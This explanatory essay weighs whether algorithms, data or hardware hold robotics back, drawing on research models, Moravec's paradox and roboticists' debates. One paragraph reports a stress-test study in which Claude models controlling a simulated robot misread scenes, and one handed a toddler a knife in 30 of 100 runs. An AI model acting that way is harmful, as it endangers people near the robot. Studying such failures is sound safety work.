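# Is robotics held back by algorithms, data or hardware?

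## What is a bottleneck in robotics, and why does it matter which one it is?

Robotics is the field that designs, builds and programs machines that sense and act on their surroundings. Forecasters disagree about what would happen to robotics once there are superhuman AI researchers, meaning AI systems that do research better and faster than the best human researchers. Some expect these systems to solve robotics soon, because they think the remaining problems are mainly in software. Others expect progress to be limited by how fast anyone can collect data and build and test machines in the physical world.

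Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a well-known statement of the first view in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness. He writes that robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved" and allows for perhaps a few years of delay. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* responds to such forecasts, arguing that very good AI would shorten the cycle of building and testing hardware but not eliminate it. Both pieces are about general-purpose robots, meaning robots that can do most human physical tasks in unfamiliar places.

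### From camera image to joint movement

A robot's sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. Most are cameras or encoders that measure joint angles, and some robots also have laser rangefinders or touch sensors. Actuators, each a motor with its gears and electronics, move the joints. A battery powers the robot if it has to travel. A computer, either on board or connected over a network, runs the policy, the program that turns sensor readings into the robot's next action. The policy is usually a neural network.

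Humanoid robots need all of this in one body. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026), their batteries last from about 90 minutes to five hours, and their software corrects their balance hundreds of times a second. Much research on manipulation (grasping, moving and changing objects) uses simpler machines, such as a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers, fixed beside a table.

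*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes such a system. To fold a shirt, the policy receives images from three cameras, one pointed at the table and one on each wrist, along with the current joint angles and a written instruction. It outputs a "chunk" of 50 successive commands. Each command is a list of 14 numbers, six for the joints of each arm and one for each gripper. The robot carries out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement.

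The network does not compute the chunk in one go. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps, a method called flow matching. If A is the current draft of the chunk and o is what the robot senses, each step is

A ← A + 0.1 × v(A, o)

where v is the network's estimate of the direction in which the draft should change. During training, engineers blend recorded movements with random noise and adjust the network until v points from the noise towards the recorded movement. The method suits tasks that people do in several ways. A network that simply averaged "left sleeve first" and "right sleeve first" would produce a movement that folds neither.

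On a consumer graphics card all this takes 73 milliseconds: 14 to encode the images, 32 to process them together with the instruction, and 27 for the ten correction steps. The robot carries out 25 of the 50 commands over half a second, then takes new pictures and computes a new chunk. During that half second the policy doesn't adjust the commands, even if the cloth slips.

The last stage is older and simpler. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a later model from the same company, sends its commands to a proportional-derivative controller. The controller drives each motor harder the further its joint is from the target angle, and damps the motion to prevent overshoot. The joints turn, the gripper drags the sleeve across, and the cameras record the result.

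Black and colleagues tested their policy on five T-shirts, with two trials for each (a trial is one attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success or failure). The robot had up to about five minutes to fold in the sleeves and make one half-fold along the length, and it succeeded almost every time. But each shirt began flat on the table, which removes much of the difficulty of laundry. A shirt is a deformable object, one that bends, stretches or flows when handled, and a crumpled shirt in a bin can start in almost any shape. To fold shirts from a bin, the team trained the policy further on data chosen for that task.

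Any part of this chain can be the bottleneck, and it is not always the part an observer would expect. An interviewee in Scientific American thought a robot would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, then learned on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its robots have none and do these tasks using vision, after enough demonstrations. The computer can also be a limit. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, can direct a robot arm to exact positions and briefly led a benchmark, ahead of some specialised robotics models. However, it pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot.

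### How a policy is made

Most manipulation policies begin with imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded examples of a task being done. In the usual procedure, described in *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. During training, the network receives one moment from the recording, predicts the next action, and is adjusted to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the person did. The recordings match what the robot's body can do because they come from that body. Collecting them this way is also expensive, because every hour of data occupies a robot and an operator.

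Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score. The robot tries the task, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely, so the policy can outperform its human demonstrators. Physical Intelligence used it to train the model in *π\*0.6* (2025), versions of which make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. Inference Magazine points out that this kind of practice is much easier for a language model, because a failed attempt at a maths problem uses little computing and breaks nothing.

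Simulation moves the practice into a program that calculates how the robot and its surroundings would move. On The TWIML AI Podcast, a roboticist recalls that running many simulated copies at once on graphics processors cut the time to train a four-legged robot from weeks to a few minutes. In one stage demonstration, a laptop sent the newest policy to the real robot every 15 seconds, and the audience could watch the robot go from falling over to taking a first step. The approach's weakness is the simulation-to-reality gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot.

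A vision-language-action model, such as π0, is a policy made by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it to output robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the design to Google's RT-2 of 2023. Google's staff teleoperated 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months, and the team used the recordings to retrain an existing vision-language model. Given a camera image and a request, RT-2 produced a string of numbers for the gripper's position, angle and opening, then repeated this with a new image. It could move a cola can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although no robot recording had included her, because it had learned to link her name and face from internet data and needed the robot recordings only for the movement.

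That division of labour explains why the design spread, because it lets data that is easy to collect replace some of the data that is hard to collect. Black and colleagues still pretrained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, from varied tasks and several kinds of robot, and then used 5 to 100 or more hours of cleaner recordings for each task. They argue that clean recordings alone would not be enough, because they contain so few mistakes that the policy doesn't learn to recover from them. By 2026 some skills carried over between robots. In tests by Ai and colleagues, π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a pair of arms for which it had no laundry training data, and did about as well as expert operators on their first attempts at teleoperating those arms.

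### Three questions inside the dispute

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most if the others stayed fixed. Suppose a laboratory has forty training methods to try and one robot, which can test two a week. A second robot would double the laboratory's pace, but a forty-first method would not change it. With twenty robots, the laboratory would finish the list in a week, and the bottleneck would then be new ideas. So a problem can be very hard without being the bottleneck, and relieving one bottleneck creates another. Aschenbrenner accepts that this logic applies to AI research too, and that if 70% of a job is automated, the remaining 30% soon limits how fast it gets done.

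People who argue about the bottleneck in robotics are often answering different questions. One is what limits progress today. On that question, the two sides can agree about the shortage but label it according to the remedy they have in mind. Aschenbrenner and Inference Magazine both note that robotics has no equivalent of the internet text that trained language models. Aschenbrenner calls this an algorithms problem because cleverer training methods might work with the data there is. Someone who expected to fill the gap by hiring teleoperators would call it a data problem.

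Another question is how much today's robots could do with the best possible policy. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, gives a rough test. In the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the right software would be enough for widespread use, because teleoperated robots can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around a cluttered room, which is more than people generally expect of robots. The test gives only a lower limit on what the machines can do, since operators often work without any sense of touch and find the controls clumsy. A good policy might do better with the same arms. But the test does not show that present machines could do everything, and Inference Magazine holds that even with an ideal policy, today's robot hands would be too weak and too insensitive for many human tasks.

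Videos of robots at work are poor evidence on this point. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that a clip may show the only success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot handle.

Limits also differ in how much more thinking would help to remove them, and a problem's difficulty is a bad guide to this. Millions of AI researchers might quickly solve an algorithmic problem that human researchers have failed to solve for a decade. Finding out whether a touch sensor survives a month of heavy use takes about a month, however simple the experiment. It can therefore be true that data limits robotics now, that robot hands set the upper limit on what present machines could do, and that more thinking would relieve the data shortage much sooner than it would produce a durable fingertip. Aschenbrenner could then be right about the next few years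 of progress, and Inference Magazine could be right about how far that progress would go without new hardware.

### How much of the work fits inside a computer

The candidate limits differ in how much of the work on them needs the physical world. The table runs roughly from least to most.

| Limit | Work a computer can do | Work that needs the world |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Designing, coding and training new methods; first tests in simulation | Confirming that a gain holds on real robots |
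| Simulation | Writing simulators, generating scenes, training models that predict video | Measuring how real objects slide, bend and break |
| Data | Learning more from each recording; using web images and human video; making synthetic examples | Operating robots, or recording people, for many hours |
| Testing | Screening out weak policies; choosing the most informative trials | Running the trials and resetting the scene after each |
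| Hands and touch sensors | Shaping parts, arranging sensors, proposing materials | Making prototypes and wearing them out |
| Motors and batteries | Modelling magnets, heat and chemistry | Making materials, building prototypes, setting up factories |

Slow testing also slows work on algorithms, the top row, because a new training method for robots eventually has to run on a robot, whereas one for a language model can be tested entirely on a computer. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* similarly argues that video doesn't capture some properties of physical objects, and that no algorithm can learn information that its data lacks. That is correct, but it doesn't establish how much of the missing information a given task needs. The tasks with the key and the peanut butter, for example, seemed to need force data but turned out not to.

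Computation could also help with the bottom rows. Inference Magazine describes research on electronic skins and artificial muscles funded by ARIA, a British government agency. AI could suggest materials for them, or a sensor layout that keeps the wiring simple. The models would still depend on laboratory measurements, and the magazine expects prototyping and manufacturing to become the binding constraint. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few years' delay includes slow physical testing and the time to start up robot production, so both sides accept that the steps in the right-hand column would take time but disagree about how much.

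### The answer from cost

A fourth answer is that return on investment limits robots. Asked to choose between hardware and software, one participant in the forum thread replies that people remain much cheaper than robots for many jobs. Software pays back quickly and benefits from being general, while hardware takes longer to pay back, and a general machine must compete with purpose-built ones that do fewer jobs more cheaply. Mike Xia, who has a commercial interest because his company, Anvil Robotics, sells robots, similarly argues in Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots* that much manual work happens at a bench, where legs add cost but no benefit.

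Another participant objected that this sounded like a hardware limit under another name, and the first largely agreed, adding that the problem was more cost and flexibility than capability. An example with invented figures shows how cost depends on the other limits. Suppose a robot costs $40,000 and lasts 10,000 working hours, or $4 an hour. Upkeep adds $2 an hour, and a supervisor who is paid $24 an hour to watch four robots adds $6. The total is $12 an hour, but the robot works at half a person's speed, so a person's hour of output costs $24, the same as the wage it would replace. A policy that worked at a person's speed without supervision would cut that to $6 with no change to the machine. But if the robot wore out after 1,000 hours, the cost would be $42 even with that policy, and durability would be the bottleneck.

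Return on investment therefore mostly measures the combined effect of the other limits in money. Expected profit also affects those limits, because it decides how many robots companies build and how much data and testing they pay for. A better control policy would raise expected profit and also allow cheaper hardware, since expensive sensors and carefully controlled workplaces partly make up for weak software. Byrnes expects that if an AI could operate a robot as well as a person can, and was cheap to run, such robots would be so profitable that billions would exist within a few years. Capable teleoperated robots already exist, which supports his claim about profitability, but the timeline depends on how fast factories can increase production of machines that companies have so far built in very small numbers.

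## Why is moving and handling things harder for machines than reasoning?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that abilities people find hard, such as playing chess, are often easy to build into a machine, while abilities people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard to build. It is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get computers to an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

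Each explanation of the paradox points to a different bottleneck. If people have an evolved way of learning that machines lack, robotics needs better algorithms. If the trouble is that nobody has recorded what hands do and feel, robotics needs that data. If human skill depends on the human body, robotics needs better hardware.

### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec argued that natural selection has had up to a billion years to improve seeing and moving but perhaps less than 100,000 to improve abstract thought, so the brain is still bad at it. In Moravec's view, reasoning is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seems hard to people. Seeing and moving seem simple because people do them so well, and mostly without conscious effort.

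Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, similarly concluded from building a robot that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert set out to make a mechanical hand and a television camera stack children's blocks. According to *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986), this took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks, some recognised the hand, and others used touch to check that a block was where the camera showed it. Even the rule against taking blocks out of the tower to build it higher proved complicated.

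Programmers cannot write down rules they don't know they follow, which is a serious problem when they program a robot by hand. This is less of a problem for machine learning, because a network can copy a skill that nobody can describe, as long as there are recordings of it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks partly blamed researchers' idea of intelligence. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he recalled that early AI researchers equated it with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", and left out things a four-year-old does easily, such as telling a cup from a chair. In the 1980s, Brooks turned to robots that only sensed and acted, with no separate reasoning. Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that AI research did not need robots, because operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them take less money, effort and expertise.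 That difference is one reason to expect software to advance first, whoever was right about intelligence.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a more careful version of the evolutionary argument. Erdil writes that age alone cannot explain the pattern, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. A skill should be hard to reproduce if it is old and if being better at it also greatly improved survival and reproduction. Such strong selection leaves little variation between people, so almost everyone can carry a cup across a room. This would explain why these skills look easy, because people tend to judge difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else.

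Erdil also argues that the human genome is too small to specify each connection in the brain. The brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The genome holds about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less. Genes can therefore specify only the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. On this account, robots are held back more by the lack of a good learning algorithm than by the lack of knowledge inherited from evolution, and superhuman AI researchers might find such an algorithm.

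The next step in the argument is that the brain must have better algorithms for the things it still does better, because leading AI systems use at least as much computing as a brain and learn from much more data. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations a second, roughly as many as one Nvidia H100 chip. The inference about algorithms is weaker for robots, because the comparison of data holds for language but not for movement, where robots have few recordings to learn from. A robot could have a learning algorithm as good as a child's and still fail for lack of experience.

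Moravec also stressed raw computing power. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he argued that eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time. Computing power looks less like the limit now. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation*, with data to mid-2025, found that the largest manipulation models were typically trained with about 1% as much computing as frontier models in other fields. Developers could have bought far more if computing was all they needed, although a model also has to run fast enough to control a moving arm.

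### Is the paradox only a matter of selection?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has tested the claim. A fair test would sample from all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers seldom discuss either group, because the easy tasks are dull and the hard ones offer little hope of progress. The tasks they do discuss are mostly those on which people and machines differ, so difficulty for one seems to predict ease for the other.

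An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes much the same argument but keeps part of the original lesson: how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, whether people find it easy or hard. One commenter adds that human ability covers a narrow band on a very wide scale, so at any given time a machine is likely to be far below the band or far above it.

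Some of Narayanan's readers replied that Moravec never meant the claim to cover every task. One reader of AI as Normal Technology restates the claim as a difference between abstractions and physical reality. Four bits can record what is on one square of a chessboard, so 32 bytes describe the whole board, but no practical amount of storage could hold a full description of a flower. This is a fair defence of the narrower claim, although a robot can put a flower in a vase without a full description of it.

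The selection argument does not explain away the gap in robotics, because household robots are unreliable whether or not researchers chose household work for its interest. But the argument does undermine the inference that robotics will stay hard because it has been hard so far. Narayanan's best example is computer vision, which people once used to illustrate the paradox because vision is among the oldest and least conscious skills. Around 2012, deep learning on graphics processors sharply improved object recognition, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out by the 1980s. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a breakthrough just as suddenly.

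Vision and walking are also problems for the evolutionary explanation. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before any of them used tools, so if older abilities were harder to build, legs should have been harder than skilled hands. By 2026, legged robots could run and dance but no robot could clean a whole kitchen, although *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) still lists locomotion as a task that is difficult for computers. Erdil's second condition, strong selection, might make the theory fit, but nobody can directly measure how strongly selection acted on hands and legs. Erdil suggests using the gap between typical and outstanding people as a rough measure, but concedes that it doesn't always work well.

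### Records, checks and reliability

Other explanations don't depend on evolution. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) treats the paradox as mainly a shortage of data. People have written down a great deal of their reasoning, but they don't post instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because readers already know how and the writer could not put it into words. Web video shows some of the movement but not how hard the hand pressed.

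Reasoning is also often easier to check than physical work. Narayanan points out that a chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, while no program can write millions of legal arguments and get accurate verdicts on them. Software can also run a piece of code or check a formal proof. A robot folding a shirt has to finish before the result can be judged, and then a person or machine has to crumple the shirt for the next trial. Because ease of checking varies within both reasoning and physical work, this explanation predicts that AI will be better at mathematics than at law, and better at physical skills that a simulator can score than at those it can't. Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical* had already made the related point that machines rival human specialists because a specialty has rules that work reliably on problems within it.

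Physical work also has to succeed at the time. Suppose a model finds a correct proof on only 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 independent attempts and a checker discards the bad ones, the chance of getting at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

A program searching for a proof can fail many times as long as one attempt works. But suppose a robot has to complete 20 steps in a row to make a meal. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of finishing without a mistake, and even at 99% the chance is only 82%. This exaggerates the difficulty, because the robot can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a spoon. But it can't undo others, such as burning an omelette, and it has only a fraction of a second to react when a glass starts to slip.

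Finally, evolution shaped the body as well as the brain. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, by Newman's count, and some of the skill we attribute to the brain may depend on them.

| Explanation | Bottleneck | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution produced a better learning algorithm | Algorithms | A better training method improves many physical skills at once, with the same data and robots |
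| Nobody recorded movement, touch and force | Data | More recordings improve skills even if the training method stays the same |
| Checking physical work is slow | Testing and simulation | Skills that a simulator can score advance first |
| Physical work must succeed in real time | Any of them, depending on what causes the errors | Tasks that forgive mistakes advance first |
| The human body is part of the skill | Hardware | Some tasks stay impossible whoever or whatever controls the robot |

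These explanations can all be partly true. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the paradox to American jobs and combines several of these explanations. It uses four measures: how much people differ in ability, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how much human and machine algorithms differ in efficiency.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

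AI reasoning advanced quickly in 2025 and 2026. By the end of 2025 language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and in 2026 AI systems proved major theorems, in many cases with proofs that software could check. Robots also improved, but at less expected tasks. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) describes humanoids that could run, dance and do backflips, while many still struggled to climb stairs or grab a glass of water. Neither of the two roboticists asked about stairs and doors in Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) considered them reliably solved. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that no existing system can crack an egg, separate it and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

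*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) collects results for individual tasks. Robots that pick items in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time. One company's robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. Physical Intelligence reports 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. Robots had demonstrated only parts of cooking a meal or assembling flat-pack furniture. All of these tasks are physical, so the difference between reasoning and handling objects cannot explain the variation. Reliability is highest where the objects are uniform, or where the company can arrange the workplace around the robot.

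Navigation is even further ahead, with commercial robots delivering food and inspecting underwater pipes. Rivière and Denain attribute this to the fact that navigation tolerates larger errors, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and training in simulation carries over to it more reliably. This fits the explanations based on checking and on reliability better than the one based on evolutionary age. Hardware also contributed to the progress of legged robots. Quanta Magazine dates a change in their agility to 2016, when electric motors began to replace heavy hydraulics.

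The best direct test of the data explanation comes from Physical Intelligence, which attempted a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, including using a key and washing a greasy pan. The company took a model it had already trained on varied robot data and trained it further on each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new recordings. The model succeeded in 52% of trials on average. A standard vision-language model given the task training but not the earlier robot data never succeeded, and got only 9% of the way through the tasks on average. This supports the data explanation, but the company builds such models and has an interest in the result, and 52% is far too low for a household robot.

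A year later, GPT-6 Astra's lead over specialised robotics models complicated the case for robot data by suggesting that some of what robot recordings supply is available from other sources, at least to a large enough model working slowly. But *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can still go wrong when a general-purpose model controls a robot. The study gave Claude models the same everyday situations in writing and as the controllers of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But because weak motors or worn fingertips cannot explain failures in a simulation, these failures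 are evidence of a problem in software or data.

In two of Holson's hardest tasks, hardware set a limit that no control policy could have overcome. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it could not peel an orange without a metal tool.

Erdil predicted in 2024 that the abstract parts of mathematics and research, including AI research, would be among the first work that AI automated, and that the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons would be automated later. The forecast has held up well so far, but this doesn't confirm the evolutionary explanation, because the data and checking explanations imply the same order. Under any of the three, superhuman AI researchers could well arrive while robots still cannot do general household work.

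## What have roboticists said is holding them back, and how has the answer changed?

Roboticists have named a different main obstacle almost every decade. In the 1980s they mostly blamed perception, planning and slow computers. Around 2015 they often complained that robots cost too much and broke too easily. Their attention then moved to learning algorithms, and since about 2021 they have usually blamed a lack of data.

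If each earlier obstacle was real and researchers removed it, they may also overcome the data shortage and then find another limit. But if roboticists' opinions have mostly followed whatever last worked elsewhere in AI, the fact that many now blame a lack of data is weak evidence about what limits robots.

### From slow computers to fragile machines

In the mid-1980s, researchers expected robots to combine elegant mathematical models with advanced computation, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Such a robot mapped the room with its sensors, planned a route across the map, and only then moved. In 1979 Moravec's Stanford Cart took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. It stopped to compute after every metre or so, and Moravec's remedy was faster computers.

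Brooks looked at the same slow robots and disagreed. According to a Deccan Herald account of his career, he watched insects get around with very little brainpower and concluded that roboticists had the wrong approach.

Faster computers did not lead to useful household robots. Scientific American's *Can Robots Be Programmed to Learn from Their Own Experiences?* describes how cheap desktops with far more processing power replaced room-sized machines. The researchers it covers thought personal robots still lacked common sense, and tried to have them learn it.

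Hardware was an obvious problem by 2015, when humanoids fell over constantly in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military contest for robots that could work in disaster zones. Sangbae Kim, an MIT roboticist, told Quanta Magazine that people had already tried reinforcement learning on robots, but that with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" whenever the policy makes a mistake. Kim's own motors give way slightly on impact. Because the current through them is closely proportional to the force they exert, they also work as force sensors, and the robot needs fewer separate ones.

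The other complaint was about price. The roboticist Chris Paxton recalls in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* that a single research arm cost around $30,000 when he was a graduate student.

### From learning algorithms to data

After deep learning transformed computer vision in 2012, many researchers hoped that robots could learn skills by trial and error instead of following hand-written rules. The best-known attempts were "arm farms", rooms of robot arms that practised day and night. In work published in 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google ran up to 14 arms over two months and recorded about 800,000 attempts to grasp objects from a bin. The arms got better at grasping, but they learned only that one skill.

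Training on real robots remained slow even with later algorithms. In Bessemer's *Researching the frontier of robotics* (2026), Philipp Wu, who later co-founded a robotics data company, says that a robot in one of his experiments needed more than 12 hours of continuous training in the real world to learn from scratch how to pick up a ball and move it.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, two years after the team taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the work had been held back by a lack of data, while other areas of AI had plenty of it. He was judging where the company would progress fastest, and did not rule out other problems in robotics.

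Paxton dates the boom in data collection to two later projects. ALOHA (2023) was a set of cheap arms that a person could teleoperate to record two-handed tasks. The Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI, replaced the robot with a hand-held tool, so people could record demonstrations anywhere. Paxton ranks both above Diffusion Policy, an important advance in training methods from the same period, because researchers using that method still needed a heavy $30,000 arm. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs little more and can do many more tasks, though its movements are less repeatable.

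On this account, data was scarce partly because there were too few cheap robots. Paxton used to favour systems that plan explicitly, but now thinks data will eventually solve robotics. He expects teleoperation to reach its limits and robots to collect much of their own data.

### The debate of May 2025

ICRA's 2025 meeting in Atlanta ended with a debate on whether data will solve robotics and automation. In *Data will solve robotics and automation*, Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) say the dispute was about methods that train generative models on large sets of demonstrations. The alternative was to give the robot explicit models, such as equations that predict how an arm and the object it holds will move.

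Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech spoke for data. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University spoke for models. Grassmann (2025) explains in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that each speaker had to defend an assigned extreme before moving towards a personal view, and that all six respected hybrid approaches. MIT CSAIL lists Garg as a supporter of a hybrid approach. *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, a written supplement presenting Garg's side of the debate, calls data indispensable but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

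Rus argued that equations work for simple, controlled tasks but cannot capture folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake gave the most concrete evidence, a two-armed robot that his team taught to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations from several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers used to program by hand. Garg added in a supplement that an incomplete model can do harm because it may exclude the best solution or make it impossible to find. Engineers have also built machines without a theory of how they work, as they did with steam engines long before anyone worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

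Billard replied that a recording is valuable only for what it adds to earlier ones. A thousand more demonstrations of the same grasp may teach a robot almost nothing, so collecting data in bulk is wasteful when tasks can vary endlessly. Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". Park pointed out that a robot that handles more than 99% of situations can still fail catastrophically in the rest, as self-driving cars have.

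Tedrake's apple example and Billard's objection are compatible. The example shows that more demonstrations can produce behaviour nobody programmed, and the objection is about how many demonstrations it will take to cover all the tasks people want done. The moderator, Ken Goldberg, has put the gap between robot data and the text used to train language models at 100,000 years. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he proposes closing it with conventional engineering.

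The two sides also overlapped. When someone in the audience asked about synthetic data, Grassmann noticed that such data comes from a model, so either side could claim it. Although Rus spoke for data, she made a claim about algorithms when she said that transformers, the networks behind most language models, were unsuitable for robots and that a different type of network would need less data.

No side in the debate represented hardware, although hardware was prominent elsewhere at the conference. *ICRA 2025 was bigger and more serious* (2025), a report from the conference, noted less emphasis on massive models than before and more new hardware.

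### Who blames what in 2026

Brett Adcock, chief executive of the humanoid maker Figure, has most clearly stated the view that a lack of data is holding robotics back. *Figure CEO* (2026), an AI-generated article from gentic.news, quotes him as saying that with "a pile of data" his company "would solve general robotics right now". Figure has not shown this, and the claim is true only if its present robots and training methods are good enough.

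*China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) reports a broader answer from Chinese executives at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, who wanted both more data and a better "brain". Yao Maoqing of the humanoid maker AgiBot said that data about the physical world was far too scarce to train world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will change. Wang Xiaogang of Ace Robotics wanted companies to improve hardware, data, models and workplaces together, because data comes from robots at work and there are too few of them.

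Others think the approach itself is wrong, as Brooks did in the 1980s. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review, *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon*. In it, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics describes the idea that more training data is the answer as fundamentally flawed, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods that succeeded for language do not work for robots. Park told Quanta Magazine that vision-language-action models were "doomed to fail" and that networks should learn physical quantities such as force and acceleration from the start.

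LeCun's position is partly about data as well. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, he estimates that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models have trained on. He wants systems that learn differently, though the same figure could be used to argue for collecting more data.

The MIT Technology Review article reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, apparently without any training on the task. The company later found small amounts of relevant training data. That weakens the evidence that such models can handle tasks they weren't trained on, but it suggests that a little relevant data can help a lot.

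Several roboticists interviewed by Quanta Magazine were most concerned about force. Present models mostly learn where to move the robot's parts. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, said that videos and demonstrations lack many of the signals needed to control force intelligently. Robots can compensate by moving slowly, which Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compared to pushing a chair with a car, something a driver can do precisely at low speed. Brooks similarly complained that touch data is missing, and predicted in Fortune (2025) that today's humanoids would be "long gone and mostly conveniently forgotten".

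This diagnosis spans hardware, data and algorithms. A robot needs a way to sense force, recorded or simulated data that includes force, and a training method that uses it.

Tedrake, like Byrnes, judges the hardware by what people can do when they teleoperate it, and he told Quanta Magazine that anyone who blames it is "making excuses". Rui Xu, former chief operating officer of K-Scale Labs, a humanoid startup that closed in 2025, takes the opposite view. In *6 lessons I learned watching a robotics startup die from the inside*, Xu (2026) describes a long argument over whether to fit end stops, pieces of metal that keep a joint from turning too far. Some colleagues thought the policy should learn the limits instead. Xu also writes that no ready-made actuators are good enough for walking, so every company has to design its own.

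But teleoperation tests what a good controller could do with an expensive, working machine, while Xu was trying to build a cheap one that would not destroy itself.

### What the speakers sell

| Speaker | What is missing | What the speaker sells or works on |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Adcock, Figure | Data | Humanoid robots |
| Yao Maoqing, AgiBot | Data for world models | Humanoid robots |
| Oana Jinga, Dexory | Data | Warehouse-scanning robots and the data they collect |
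| Philipp Wu | Human skill transferred to robots | Recordings of teleoperated robots |
| Yann LeCun | A different approach | World models |
| Jonathan Hurst, Agility Robotics | A different approach | Humanoid robots for warehouses |
| Frank Park, Seoul National University | Networks that learn physics | Academic research |
| Russ Tedrake, MIT | Better control, learned from large datasets | Academic research on such models |
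| Rui Xu, formerly K-Scale Labs | Well-engineered machines | Ran the startup's supply chain |
| Robbie Dickson, Firgelli | Actuators, rare earths and manufacturing | Actuators |

People often name the shortage that their own product would fill. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, Jinga says the industry lacks data and that Dexory has "data that no one else has". Dickson's list of bottlenecks is in a comment under Xu's article. Devanthro, which makes teleoperated robots, reports in *Alona on Stage at ICRA 2025 in Atlanta* (2025) that its main lesson from the debate was that algorithms are secondary for now, although half the speakers had argued against that conclusion.

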